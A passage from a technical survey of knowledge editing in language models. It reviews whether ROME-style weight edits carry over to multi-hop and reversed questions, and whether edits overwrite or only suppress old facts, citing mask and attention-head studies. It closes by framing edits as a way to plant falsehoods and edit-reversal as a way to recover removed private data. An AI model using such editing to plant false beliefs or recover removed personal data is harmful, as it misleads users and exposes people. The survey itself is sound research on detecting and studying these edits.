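They also sorted 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models. GPT-2 XL repeated the old answer in 27% of its failures, declined to answer in 31%, and gave a wrong object or unrelated text in 42%. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figures were 20.5%, 45% and 34.5%. So in most failures, the edit affected the dependent fact but didn't lead the model to the right answer.

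### Questions that take several steps

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested whether edits propagate by using multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two to four facts. For example, answering "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" requires knowing who the Prime Minister is and who that person's spouse is. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister, the answer should change too.

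Each question relies on a chain of facts, all of which GPT-J knew before editing. One dataset inserts up to four false facts per question, and another uses real changes between 2021 and 2023, with one edit per question. Each question comes in three wordings, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly. The last column gives results when the prompt encouraged the model to write out its reasoning first.

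| Edits | Model | Method | Knows every fact in the chain (%) | Multi-hop questions (%) | With written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | GPT-J | No edit | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| False facts | GPT-J | ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| False facts | GPT-J | MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| False facts | Vicuna-7B | No edit | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| False facts | Vicuna-7B | ROME | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
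| Real changes | GPT-J | No edit | 100.0 | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| Real changes | GPT-J | ROME | 97.7 | 0.3 | 11.3 |

Unedited GPT-J answered only 40.5% of the questions even though it could recall every fact they required, so 40.5% is a fairer target for an edited model than 100%. Even that may be too high, because some of the original answers could have appeared directly in GPT-J's training data, for instance in an article about the Prime Minister's wife, while no such article exists for a made-up fact.

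Written reasoning helped most on two-hop questions about false facts. ROME-edited GPT-J answered 37.3% of them, compared with 39.5% for the unedited model. On three-hop questions the figures were 10.0% and 31.1%, and on four-hop questions 7.7% and 52.4%. Once the model has written "Bordeaux is in France", "France" is part of its input and its key passes through the edited matrix, so the remaining step is an ordinary question about the edited fact. Longer chains often contain several edits, which may interfere with each other, but interference can't explain the poor results on real changes, where each question involved only one edit.

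### Why an edit misses the second step

The contrast between direct answers and written reasoning suggests that much of the problem lies in where and when the edit takes effect. ROME changes one matrix's output for the key at the end of "France", but the prompt "The capital of the country where Bordeaux lies is" does not contain that word. The model needs several layers to work out that the country is France. Suppose the edited matrix is in layer 6 and a vector that represents France forms only at layer 12. By then, layer 6 has already processed a vector that represented Bordeaux, and the edit barely changes the matrix's output for that vector. The model doesn't run layer 6 again at that position, and any later layers that connect France with Paris are unedited.

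A vector for France that forms early enough may still not trigger the edit. It forms at a different word and in a different context, so its key may overlap too little with the edited one. In early informal tests, for example, after an edit changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, GPT-2 answered "English" when the prompt gave her name but "French" when it described her by one of her films.

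A question about the river that runs through the capital of France uses the edited fact, that the capital is Lyon, in its first step. The prompt names France, so the edit can supply a signal for Lyon straight away. Later layers must then retrieve Lyon's river, and an edit in a late layer leaves few layers to do this. The best layer to edit therefore depends on whether a question uses the edited fact in its first or second step, which an editor can't know in advance.

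In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-J could use edited facts to answer two-hop questions from MQuAKE. The edited fact was the first step in 240 cases and the second in 359. Their prompts encouraged the model to answer directly, without written reasoning. They measured specificity and fluency separately on 100 CounterFact records.

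| Layers edited | Correct, edited fact first (%) | Correct, edited fact second (%) | Specificity (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 | 620.9 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 | 617.9 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 | 602.1 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 543.2 |
| 5 and 20 | 27.5 | 6.4 | 60.8 | 515.4 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 | 289.8 |

The results for single layers fit the explanation. Edits to early layers worked better when the edited fact came first, and edits to late layers when it came second. He and colleagues call the failure of early-layer edits on the second step "hopping too late", a term from Biran and colleagues (2024).

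Late edits also work less well when a question is reworded, which limits how much they can help. When the edited fact was the second step, the model gave the new answer to 79.7% of direct, reworded questions about it after edits to layer 5, but to only 28.1% after edits to layer 20. He and colleagues compared the subject's keys in original and reworded prompts and found that their average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25. A reworded prompt therefore often produces a key too different from the original to trigger a late edit.

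Their remedy, Redundant Editing, computes a separate ROME edit for each of several layers and puts all the edited matrices into the model, so that the new fact is available at several depths. Editing six layers raised average accuracy over the two kinds of question from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0% and the text became much more repetitive.

Some of the improvement may be overgeneralization rather than reasoning. All of the gain came from questions in which the edited fact was the second step, and the correct answer to those questions is the edited object itself. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, a model that answers "Spain" to almost any question about a building's location will also get the two-hop question right. The low specificity shows that the six-layer edits did cause the model to prefer the edited object where it didn't belong. When the edited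 fact was the first step, the correct answer was a different object, and accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

He and colleagues found a related problem on multi-step questions where the edited fact answers the first step. After an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a model asked which country the world's tallest building is in may answer "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". When they removed the first-step answer from the model's options, it got more questions right. These additional questions made up 29.8% of all those it then answered correctly with an edit at layer 5 and 55.8% with six edited layers, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model. They suggest that the edit adds a signal strong enough to drown out the rest of the reasoning. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) instead attribute failed propagation to suppression of the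 old fact, which the next section covers.

### Edits that work in one direction

The logical generalization test includes relations that can be queried in either direction, but a ROME edit works in only one. In early informal tests, GPT-2 was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When a prompt mentioned Rome but not the tower, the edited model wrote about the Colosseum. It also still associated Paris with the Eiffel Tower, so it placed the tower in either city depending on the prompt.

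In the same tests, editing where cheese comes from did not change the answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese. RippleEdits found much better results for aliases, possibly because many share words with the original name, as "Prince Roger Nelson" does with "Prince".

Models trained on "A is B" tend to fail when asked for "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in edited models with a benchmark called BAKE. One BAKE edit makes Paris the capital of England. The forward question is "Which country is Paris the capital of?" and the reverse question is "What is the capital of England?" When a reverse question could have several correct answers, such as naming a book by a given author, BAKE uses a yes-or-no question instead.

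In tests of nine editing methods, including ROME, on five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, most methods did badly on reverse questions. After AlphaEdit changed Llama-3-8B, the model answered 98.45% of the forward questions correctly but only 0.88% of the reverse ones. The model had to know the original reverse fact before editing, so the new answer, such as "Paris", had to beat an established one, such as "London". But most methods didn't even make the new answer more likely, so it wasn't narrowly losing to the old one.

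Part of the cause may be how models store facts. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied training methods that let models answer in both directions. They found little evidence that these models represent a fact independently of direction. Their measurements were instead consistent with the models storing the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. If so, changing one would leave the other intact.

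*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about models that fill in masked words anywhere in a text. These models can take a question in either direction, but an update fitted to one key may still not affect the answer to the reverse question. The paper's editing method, Multi-View Edit, therefore installs keys from both sides of a statement.

Whether an edit carries over to related facts may depend on the model as well as the editing method. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on a dataset of relational facts. Some of the models learned a bilinear representation, in which each relation has a matrix that links the subject's vector to the object's and can be used in both directions. Edits to these models carried over to the reverse of the edited fact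 and to other facts that depended on it, but edits to models without this structure did not.

### Edits with no agreed consequences

These benchmarks require a list of what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that for many edits nobody can write one. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. In the classical theory from the 1980s, an agent whose old beliefs contradict new information should give up the ones that explain the least. Philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing those beliefs but have not agreed on one.

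One of their examples is an edit that makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots. Both men could then be American, Canadian, or citizens of a third country. A benchmark that tests Obama's nationality after this edit needs a correct answer, but the edit does not determine one. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but people can reasonably disagree about which world that is in cases like this.

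Hase and colleagues describe twelve such problems. Some concern missing information. A statement that the Space Needle is in London comes with no source or evidence, so nothing indicates how much weight a model should give it. Two rational agents can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence if their other beliefs differ, so an editor would need to know the model's existing beliefs before judging its response. Even experts might disagree about probabilities, such as how likely a newly discovered vertebrate species is to be venomous.

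Other problems concern the model itself. A language model trained on many writers may imitate different people in different contexts instead of holding one set of beliefs, in which case it isn't clear whose belief an edit changes. Its training also never required it to revise its beliefs, because the training text stayed the same. A few steps of optimization on one sentence may therefore have nothing to do with how the model would rationally respond to new information.

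The objection applies to parts of the benchmarks above. In one MQuAKE question, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question asks which city the creator's employer is based in, and the expected answer is "Beijing". But someone who heard that James Watt created *WALL-E* might reasonably think of a different James Watt, since the engineer who worked at Glasgow died in 1819. BAKE likewise assumes that if Paris is the capital of England, London no longer is.

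Uncertainty about which facts should change does not account for most of the failures, however. Changing France's capital should not change its currency, for example, and ROME scored poorly on questions of that kind. Its failures on MQuAKE's edits based on real changes are even harder to dismiss, because the consequences of those changes were already known. ROME's accuracy on them was 0.3% when the model did not write out its reasoning.

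### A test with exact answers

Because there is no agreed answer to which other facts should change, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world in which they could calculate it. They generated 204 million tokens of text based on Wikidata and specified which properties depended on others, such as a person's occupation depending on where that person studied. The researchers then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on the text, and it memorized more than 90% of the 100,000 underlying facts.

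They then fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, to the same text. It treats each edit as a large number of new observations and works out the dependent facts from them:

p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) · p(school | person)

The probability that someone is an architect is a sum over all schools of the probability that they studied at each school times the fraction of its students who are architects. Suppose 70% of people from school A and 10% of those from school B are architects, and an edit makes it 95% likely that someone studied at B, leaving 5% for A. The probability that this person is an architect is then 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.13, and the edited language model should assign roughly this probability.

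Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a form of fine-tuning that adds a rank-one update to the MLP down-projections. They cite evidence that this method performs about as well as ROME. Across 5,000 test cases, the edited model always gave the new fact when asked for it directly, and its answers about other subjects barely changed. When the Bayesian model also changed its answer about a dependent fact, the edited transformer agreed with it only 1% of the time. One edit gave the writer Grace Stone Coates a new university. Her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer kept the old one.

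The transformer also failed at basic logic, since learning a new fact didn't lead it to accept the same sentence with "is true" added at the end. It was already inconsistent about such pairs of sentences before editing, and the edits made this worse.

Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. The standard also depends on how they set up the Bayesian model, whose formula infers a person's occupation only from the school, even if the text states the occupation directly many times. A reader who had seen Coates described as a producer might sensibly still believe it after learning that she had studied elsewhere. Hase and colleagues note that other Bayesian models could serve as the standard, so the 1% measures how far the transformer was from one of the possible reasonable standards.

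### Giving the model the new fact in the prompt

A simpler check is to leave the weights alone, write the new fact into the prompt, and see what the model infers from it. If the model gives the expected answers, the benchmark's questions are clear enough and the model can make the inference.

Cohen and colleagues did this with prompts of the form "Imagine that Lyon would have been the capital of France", followed by the test question. Averaged over the three groups of facts, these prompts beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 points on LLaMA. For popular subjects, LLaMA scored 57.2% on logical generalization with the prompts and 22.0% after ROME edits. It also retained 78.0% of its other facts about the subject with the prompts, compared with 20.6% after ROME edits.

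In the BAKE experiments, a prompting method called IKE also raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on reversed questions to 51.78%, compared with 0.88% for AlphaEdit. Xu and colleagues warn that prompt-based edits depend on the text staying in the prompt and sometimes lead to irrelevant answers.

For multi-hop questions, Zhong and colleagues designed MeLLo, which stores edits as sentences outside the model. The model splits a question into smaller ones and answers each in turn. After each answer, MeLLo retrieves the most relevant stored edit, and the model corrects its answer if the two conflict. When GPT-J was tested with the edits for one question at a time, MeLLo answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts, nearly the same as the unedited model's 39.5% on the original facts. ROME reached 19.9% when the model wrote out its reasoning. Part of MeLLo's advantage comes from splitting up the question,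 which lets the model deal with one fact at a time.

The approach also has limits. When MeLLo stored the edits for all 3,000 questions together, its accuracy with GPT-J fell to 14.2%. With GPT-3.5, a stronger model from OpenAI, it fell from 52.1% to 30.9%, partly because the search found every edit a question needed in only 59.7% of cases. In the RippleEdits tests, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on logical generalization for popular subjects, often because it declined to answer.

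Still, these results show that models of 7 or 8 billion parameters can often work out consequences that they miss after a weight edit. This is probably because a sentence in the prompt contains both "Lyon" and "France", and attention can copy information from either at many layers, whereas ROME's edit depends on one key at one layer. Other ways of changing the weights need not have this limitation. A later section covers fine-tuning on synthetic documents that describe the new fact and its consequences from many angles.

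## Whether an edit overwrites the old fact or suppresses it

An edit overwrites a fact if the edited weights link the Space Needle to Seattle no more strongly than to other cities. It suppresses the fact if the weights still hold that link and the edit only stops the model from outputting "Seattle". The tests described so far can't distinguish between the two.

In the edited layer, ROME's formula guarantees that the new output fully replaces the old one only for the key k\*. For any other key, the formula scales the change by p, the overlap coefficient from earlier. Suppose the Space Needle's name appears in a new context with a key for which p is 0.6, and the original matrix returned nearly the same vector for that key as for k\*. The output is then about 60% of the new vector plus 40% of the old one. ROME doesn't change the model's other weights, so whatever information they hold about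 Seattle remains after any edit. Whether that information is enough for the model to give the old answer is an open question.

An experiment can test whether the old fact survives an edit by disturbing the edited model and checking whether it returns to the old answer, "Seattle". The disturbance must not contain that answer, because a model can repeat a word from its prompt. The model also has to pick Seattle out of all possible cities. If the experiment only compares Seattle with the new answer, Paris, anything that makes Paris less likely looks like a recovery of the old fact.

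### Superficial editing

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested edited models by adding text before the prompt. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the edited object on the usual prompt but returns to the original object when certain text comes first. In their example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as President of the United States names Joe Biden again when the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes before the prompt.

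They used three kinds of text. For an edit from Seattle to Paris, these would be:

- a summary of the Wikipedia article on Seattle, up to three sentences long
- the word "Seattle" repeated several times
- a question such as "Is the Space Needle located in Seattle?"

The table shows how often LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the original object on cases from CounterFact. The efficacy figures are for the cases with Wikipedia text, but were measured without that text. PMET is another successor of ROME.

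| Method | Efficacy (%) | Wikipedia summary (%) | Repetition (%) | Question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0 | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| r-ROME | 96.6 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 40.5 |
| MEMIT | 100.0 | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| PMET | 94.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 39.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 100.0 | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |
| MEND | 98.3 | 35.2 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |

These rates cover only a selected set of failed edits. Xie and colleagues started with facts the model got right, edited them separately with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and pooled the cases in which the added text brought the original object back. Every case in the pool is therefore a failure for at least one of the three methods, so their rates in each column should add up to at least 100%. For the question, they add up to 109.3%, barely above that minimum.

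AlphaEdit was not one of the three methods used to choose the cases, but its edits reverted to the original object in 72.5% of those with Wikipedia text, a higher rate than for any of the three. The weakness evidently extends beyond older methods, although AlphaEdit's rate comes from facts that had already proved fragile. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the largest model tested, the corresponding rates were 59.5% for ROME and 72.6% for AlphaEdit.

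These results are less clearly evidence of suppression, because all three kinds of text contain the original object. The model may answer "Seattle" because it has just read the word, even if it no longer stores a link between Seattle and the Space Needle. A useful control would put a summary of the article on Chicago before the prompt and count how often the model answered "Chicago". Xie and colleagues report no such control. Their results show that an edit with perfect efficacy can fail in an ordinary context, but they are weak evidence that the old fact survived in the weights.

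### Attention heads that write the old answer

To find the cause, Xie and colleagues ran the edited models with and without the added text, and copied one state at a time from the run with the text into the run without it. States from early layers at the subject's last token made the edited object less likely. States from late layers at the prompt's last token had a larger effect and made the original object more likely than the edited one.

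The logit lens showed a similar result. The added text weakened the signal for the edited object at the subject's last token in roughly layers 5 to 15 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The original object still ranked below the edited one in those layers, so the early layers were not recovering the old answer. The added text changes the subject's key, and a smaller p would weaken the edit in this way, but the researchers did not measure the overlap between keys.

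The original object appeared later, at the end of the prompt, when certain attention heads wrote vectors that the logit lens decoded as that object. When Xie and colleagues set the output of these heads to zero in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME, the original object's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the edited object's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The original object remained more probable than the edited one in all three models they tested, with both ROME and MEMIT, so these heads are only part of the cause.

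Xie and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition to the heads' output matrices and looked for the vectors that carried the old answer. In some heads, the top five tokens decoded from a combination of the chosen vectors included the original object in more than 70% of cases and the edited object in about 6% at most. From this, they conclude that the vectors encode the original knowledge. However, they had chosen the vectors because removing them made the original object less likely, so it isn't surprising that the vectors decode to that word.

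An attention head that copies "Seattle" from the added text could write it through the same vectors as a head that recalls it from its weights. Knowing whether the heads attend to "Seattle" in the added text or to "Space Needle" would help distinguish copying from recall, but the paper doesn't report this.

Xie and colleagues found similar heads in LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct after training it to forget information about particular subjects. For each question, they used optimization to find a suffix that made the model give the answer it had learned to refuse. Removing the strongest 10% of the singular vectors then lowered the answer's probability from 54.0% to 29.0%. The suffixes were selected for producing the answer, though they didn't summarize it. The test used only 50 questions, but it suggests that late heads can bring back an answer after other kinds of training too.

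### Self-repair and spare copies of a fact

A model could also give the old answer after an edit because it has more than one way to reach it. The main evidence people cite for this is self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for damage to an earlier part. For example, if an attention head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right answer, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

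In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output from a different prompt, then recorded how later layers' direct contributions to the answer's logit changed. They used 1,209 CounterFact prompts and a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. When they replaced the output of attention layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of what the logit had lost.

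McGrath and colleagues found that the model compensated for damage in two ways. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer, which could mean that it had its own access to the fact. In others, late MLP layers that normally suppress the most probable token suppressed it less, which doesn't require a spare copy of the fact. At layer 23 of 32, where compensation tracked the damage most closely, almost all of the compensation came from these MLP layers.

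In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced the output of individual heads on ordinary text and found self-repair in several families of models. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They attribute possibly 30% of it to the normalization before the output. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the stream vector, and normalization then scales up everything left, including other signals for the right answer.

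Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent backups are parts that were working against the signal all along. They studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each, they varied the strength λ of the signal from one or two important neurons, from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed). They found that a later neuron's contribution to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

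contribution = own + γλ

For example, if "own" is 1 and γ is −3, the neuron contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 once the signal is gone. It appears to compensate for the missing signal, although neither number has changed. The researchers examined 81 neurons and other directions downstream. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had chosen all 81 for their links to words about truth, so the proportions may differ for other tasks, including recall of facts.

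None of the three studies edited a fact. Because of self-repair, removing a part of the model can reveal little about how much that part contributed, which is a good reason for caution about all experiments that remove parts. Self-repair is weaker evidence that the model stores a second copy of a fact elsewhere. The attention heads that Geva and colleagues found are better evidence of a second copy, because their weights map some subjects directly to their answers.

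### One mask that reverses many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov and colleagues disturbed the edited weights instead of the prompt. They looked for a set of positions in the edited matrix that would reverse an edit when set to zero, and asked whether the same positions would work for edits of different facts. They marked these positions with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry removes the weights where the mask has a zero.

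They trained one mask on 3,000 separate ROME edits of CounterFact facts, each with its own edited matrix. The training adjusted only the mask, and minimized

β · KL + max(0, share removed − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − log[P(original object) / P(edited object)])

The KL term keeps the masked model's output close to the unedited model's. The second term discourages the mask from removing more than 10% of the matrix. The last term is zero only when the original object is at least e³ (about 20) times as probable as the edited object.

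Holmov and colleagues then applied the mask to 1,700 edits not used to train it, from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits in one batch, trained a mask on the last edited layer only, and tested it on another 1,000 edits. The table shows the results on held-out edits. Its column for top predictions shows how often the masked model and the unedited model had the same most probable token.

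| Method | Model | Weights removed from the layer (%) | Original object preferred (%) | Same top prediction (%) | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 | 77 | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 10.0 | 79 | 72 | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME | Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 15.3 | 68 | 66 | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 | 78 | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
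| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 8.8 | 78 | 65 | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 7.9 | 70 | 60 | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Before masking, the models edited with ROME ranked the original object above the new one in at most 1.7% of cases. The mask also repaired GPT-2 XL after some edits that had ruined it. In the worst case, perplexity fell from almost 22 million to 55.

This is a better test of suppression than adding text to the prompt. The mask was not trained on the subjects in the test edits, so it could not have stored their original objects. If it restores "Seattle" for a landmark among those subjects, the answer probably comes from the model itself.

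### Whether edits work through excess attention

Holmov and colleagues also tried to explain why the mask works. They used the logit lens to measure how much each layer's MLP and attention outputs added to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP output at the edited layer added 4.55 to the edited object's logit, compared with 0.13 for the original object before the edit. Later attention layers also added much more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the increase in attention's contribution came mainly from layers 19 to 21. In both models, the contributions of MLP layers after the edited one changed much less, and the mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention.

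They conclude from this that an edit produces a signal so strong that later attention layers carry it instead of the old answer. They call this overattention and consider it the mechanism that makes edits succeed.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, had already described excess attention, but as a harmful side effect. They edited GPT-J with ROME and then asked about other properties of the edited subject. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, the model may complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". The model ranked the correct answer above the edited object in 79.7% of such cases before editing and 11.9% after.

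The more the edit increased attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's last token, the more probable the edited object tended to be in these wrong answers (a correlation of 0.53 for the heads that changed most). This extra attention causes at least some of the damage. When Wang and colleagues restored the unedited model's attention weights in ten middle-to-upper layers, the edited object's probability fell by 54.0% on one of their two tests and by 89.6% on the other.

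They then added a penalty to ROME's search for v\* that applies whenever a head attends to the subject on the edit prompt more than any head in that layer did before the edit. If edits depended on excess attention, the penalty should have made them fail. Efficacy on GPT-J fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%, and the changes on Llama-3-8B and GPT-NeoX were similarly small. Generalization on GPT-J fell from 99.6% to 96.4%, while the score for other properties of the subject rose from 11.9% to 27.8%.

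The penalty reduces excess attention without eliminating it, so ROME edits might still depend on some of it. Wang and colleagues also measured attention weights, which determine how much a head takes from each word, whereas Holmov and colleagues measured what attention layers add to the answer's logit. A head can add more without attending more if the vector it copies has become larger, and ROME enlarges that vector. The evidence from the mask therefore doesn't establish that edited models attend more to the subject.

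We would also expect a stronger contribution from attention if the edit overwrote the old fact. In the usual account of recall, attention has to carry the answer from the subject to the end of the prompt, whatever the weights contain. Even if ROME had replaced "Seattle" completely, attention would still have to carry "Paris" there.

Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits need the masked weights by keeping the mask in place while they ran ROME. Editing success fell from 98% to 38%. They take this as proof that the mechanism is necessary, because ROME could not work around the mask. However, ROME doesn't search for edits that avoid the masked weights. Its rank-one update spreads the change across the whole matrix, and the mask deletes part of it. A method that adjusted only the other 90% of the weights might still succeed, and more than a third of ROME's edits worked even with the mask.

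### The case for suppression, step by step

The argument of Holmov and colleagues has four steps:

1. A model can retrieve a fact in several ways, so changing one layer should leave some of them intact.
2. An edit succeeds because its strong signal keeps the old answer from reaching the output.
3. Removing a small part of the edited weights brings the old answer back, so the edit had not erased it.
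4. One mask does this for many different facts, so all the edits rely on the same mechanism, and methods like ROME can only suppress facts.

A model plausibly has several ways to retrieve a fact, though self-repair is not the best evidence for this. The claim about the strong signal rests on the attention measurements, which are consistent with both overwriting and suppression. The case for suppression therefore depends mostly on the mask's ability to restore old answers.

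The main score counts an edit as reversed if the original object is more probable than the edited one. Like CounterFact's scores, it compares only these two objects and leaves out every other answer. Suppose an edit had erased every trace of Seattle, and the mask then removed the signal for Paris. The model would have no reason to favour either city, so across many such edits the original object would still be more probable about half the time. The baseline for the scores of 82%, 79% and 68% is therefore 50%, or somewhat higher if true objects tend to be more common words than false ones.

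Unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the false object in 22.2% of CounterFact cases, so perfectly restoring its preferences would give a score of about 78% if the ten relations are typical. The mask scored 82%, which suggests that it either restores nearly all of these preferences or sometimes creates one that the unedited model didn't have.

The match in top predictions is a stricter measure, and ROME's 66% to 77% is far above chance. But it compares the output with the unedited model's top prediction, which often was not the original object. The original object's average probability was 4.5% in unedited GPT-2 XL and 0.0025% in LLaMA-3.2, though the second figure is so low that it may reflect a problem with how the researchers scored the answers. A match therefore shows that the model behaves as it did before the edit, but not always that it predicts the original object, such as "Seattle".

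The mask learned to favour original objects over edited ones, and the training and test edits used the same ten relations. The 3,000 training facts had only 236 different original objects, and the test facts had 204, so many answers probably occurred in both sets. A mask might learn that certain languages or countries are usually the true answer.

To check this, Holmov and colleagues applied the ROME masks to 1,000 edits from ten other relations. On GPT-2 XL, the original object came out ahead in 77% of cases, close to the 82% for familiar relations. On LLaMA-3.2, the figure fell from 79% for familiar relations to 59%, not far above the 50% expected without any memory of the original. These results answer the objection fairly well for GPT-2 XL but leave much of it unanswered for LLaMA-3.2. They report no such test for Qwen-2.5 or for MEMIT.

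An appendix compares the trained mask with simpler rules for choosing which weights to remove. Zeroing the 30% of weights that changed most during the edit reversed over 90% of edits on both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. Rules that removed whole columns matched this only when they removed 90% to 100% of the matrix, and their success rose roughly in proportion to the amount removed. Removing an arbitrary tenth of the layer is therefore unlikely to have the trained mask's effect.

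However, the paper doesn't report results for a random mask of the same size, or for a mask trained to favour a randomly chosen third object, such as Chicago, over the edited one. The second control would be more informative. If it scored almost as well as the original mask on unseen edits, the original result would mostly reflect a weaker signal for Paris, but if it scored close to 50%, the difference would be good evidence that the model had kept specific information about Seattle.

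The mask sets weights to zero instead of restoring their values from before the edit, so it deletes whatever training had stored at those positions along with the edit's changes. If the old answer comes back, it must come from the remaining weights of that matrix or from other layers, which the edit never changed. The experiment does not distinguish between these sources, so "Seattle" could return even if ROME had completely replaced what the edited layer stored about it.

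The mask may counteract the edit rather than remove it. By the researchers' measure, the edit's changes were about a tenth as large at the masked positions as in the matrix overall, and only 18% of the masked weights were among those the edit had changed a lot. Much of what the mask deletes is therefore original weight. The deletions are concentrated in a few of the layer's output dimensions, and in GPT-2 XL the mask removes 74.6% of the weights for one of them. Deleting original weights in this pattern might produce an output that offsets the edit, in which case the model would return to its old answer with most of the edit still in place.

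ROME's updates may resemble each other whether they overwrite or suppress the old fact, simply because ROME uses the same layer, the same matrix C and the same kind of search for every fact. The mask also failed on 18% to 32% of unseen ROME edits, which may work differently. Holmov and colleagues did not train masks for AlphaEdit or for methods that use an editing network, and they list these as future work. Their suggestion that locate-then-edit methods may only be able to suppress a fact therefore goes well beyond their evidence, which covers two methods and three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

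Despite these objections, the result for GPT-2 XL is fairly strong. After most ROME edits, the model still contains enough information to favour the original object, including for subjects and relations not used to train the mask. This is evidence against complete overwriting in the model as a whole, but it leaves open whether the edited matrix itself still holds the old fact. The evidence from the two larger models supports the same conclusion less strongly. A later section covers a method that reverses edits using the matrix's singular values, without a trained mask.

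Holmov and colleagues also propose that edits fail to spread to related facts because they suppress the old fact. If the old fact were still active elsewhere in the model, the edited model should often give answers that follow from it. But GPT-2 XL repeated the old answer in only about a quarter of the failures that Cohen and colleagues sorted, and a surviving copy of the old fact does not explain the rest.

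## Reading an edit from the changed weights

A ROME edit changes the model's weights whether it overwrites the old fact or suppresses it, and those changes can reveal the edit. Someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share models, may want to know whether an edit has planted a falsehood in it. An attacker may want to find out what a developer edited out, such as a person's phone number.

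Either of them may ask whether someone edited the model, what fact the edit inserted, and who or what that fact is about. What they can learn depends on their access.

| Access | Was the model edited? | What does the edit say? | Whom is it about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the edited model | A classifier can judge one given fact at a time | Only the right question brings it out | Only the right question brings it out |
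| Edited weights | Some models show clear signs | The edited object, for some editing methods | Not tested in the studies below |
| Weights before and after | Yes, by subtraction | The prompt and the original object, given a list of prompts | The subject, given a list of names |

The evidence comes from models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Signs in the model's answers

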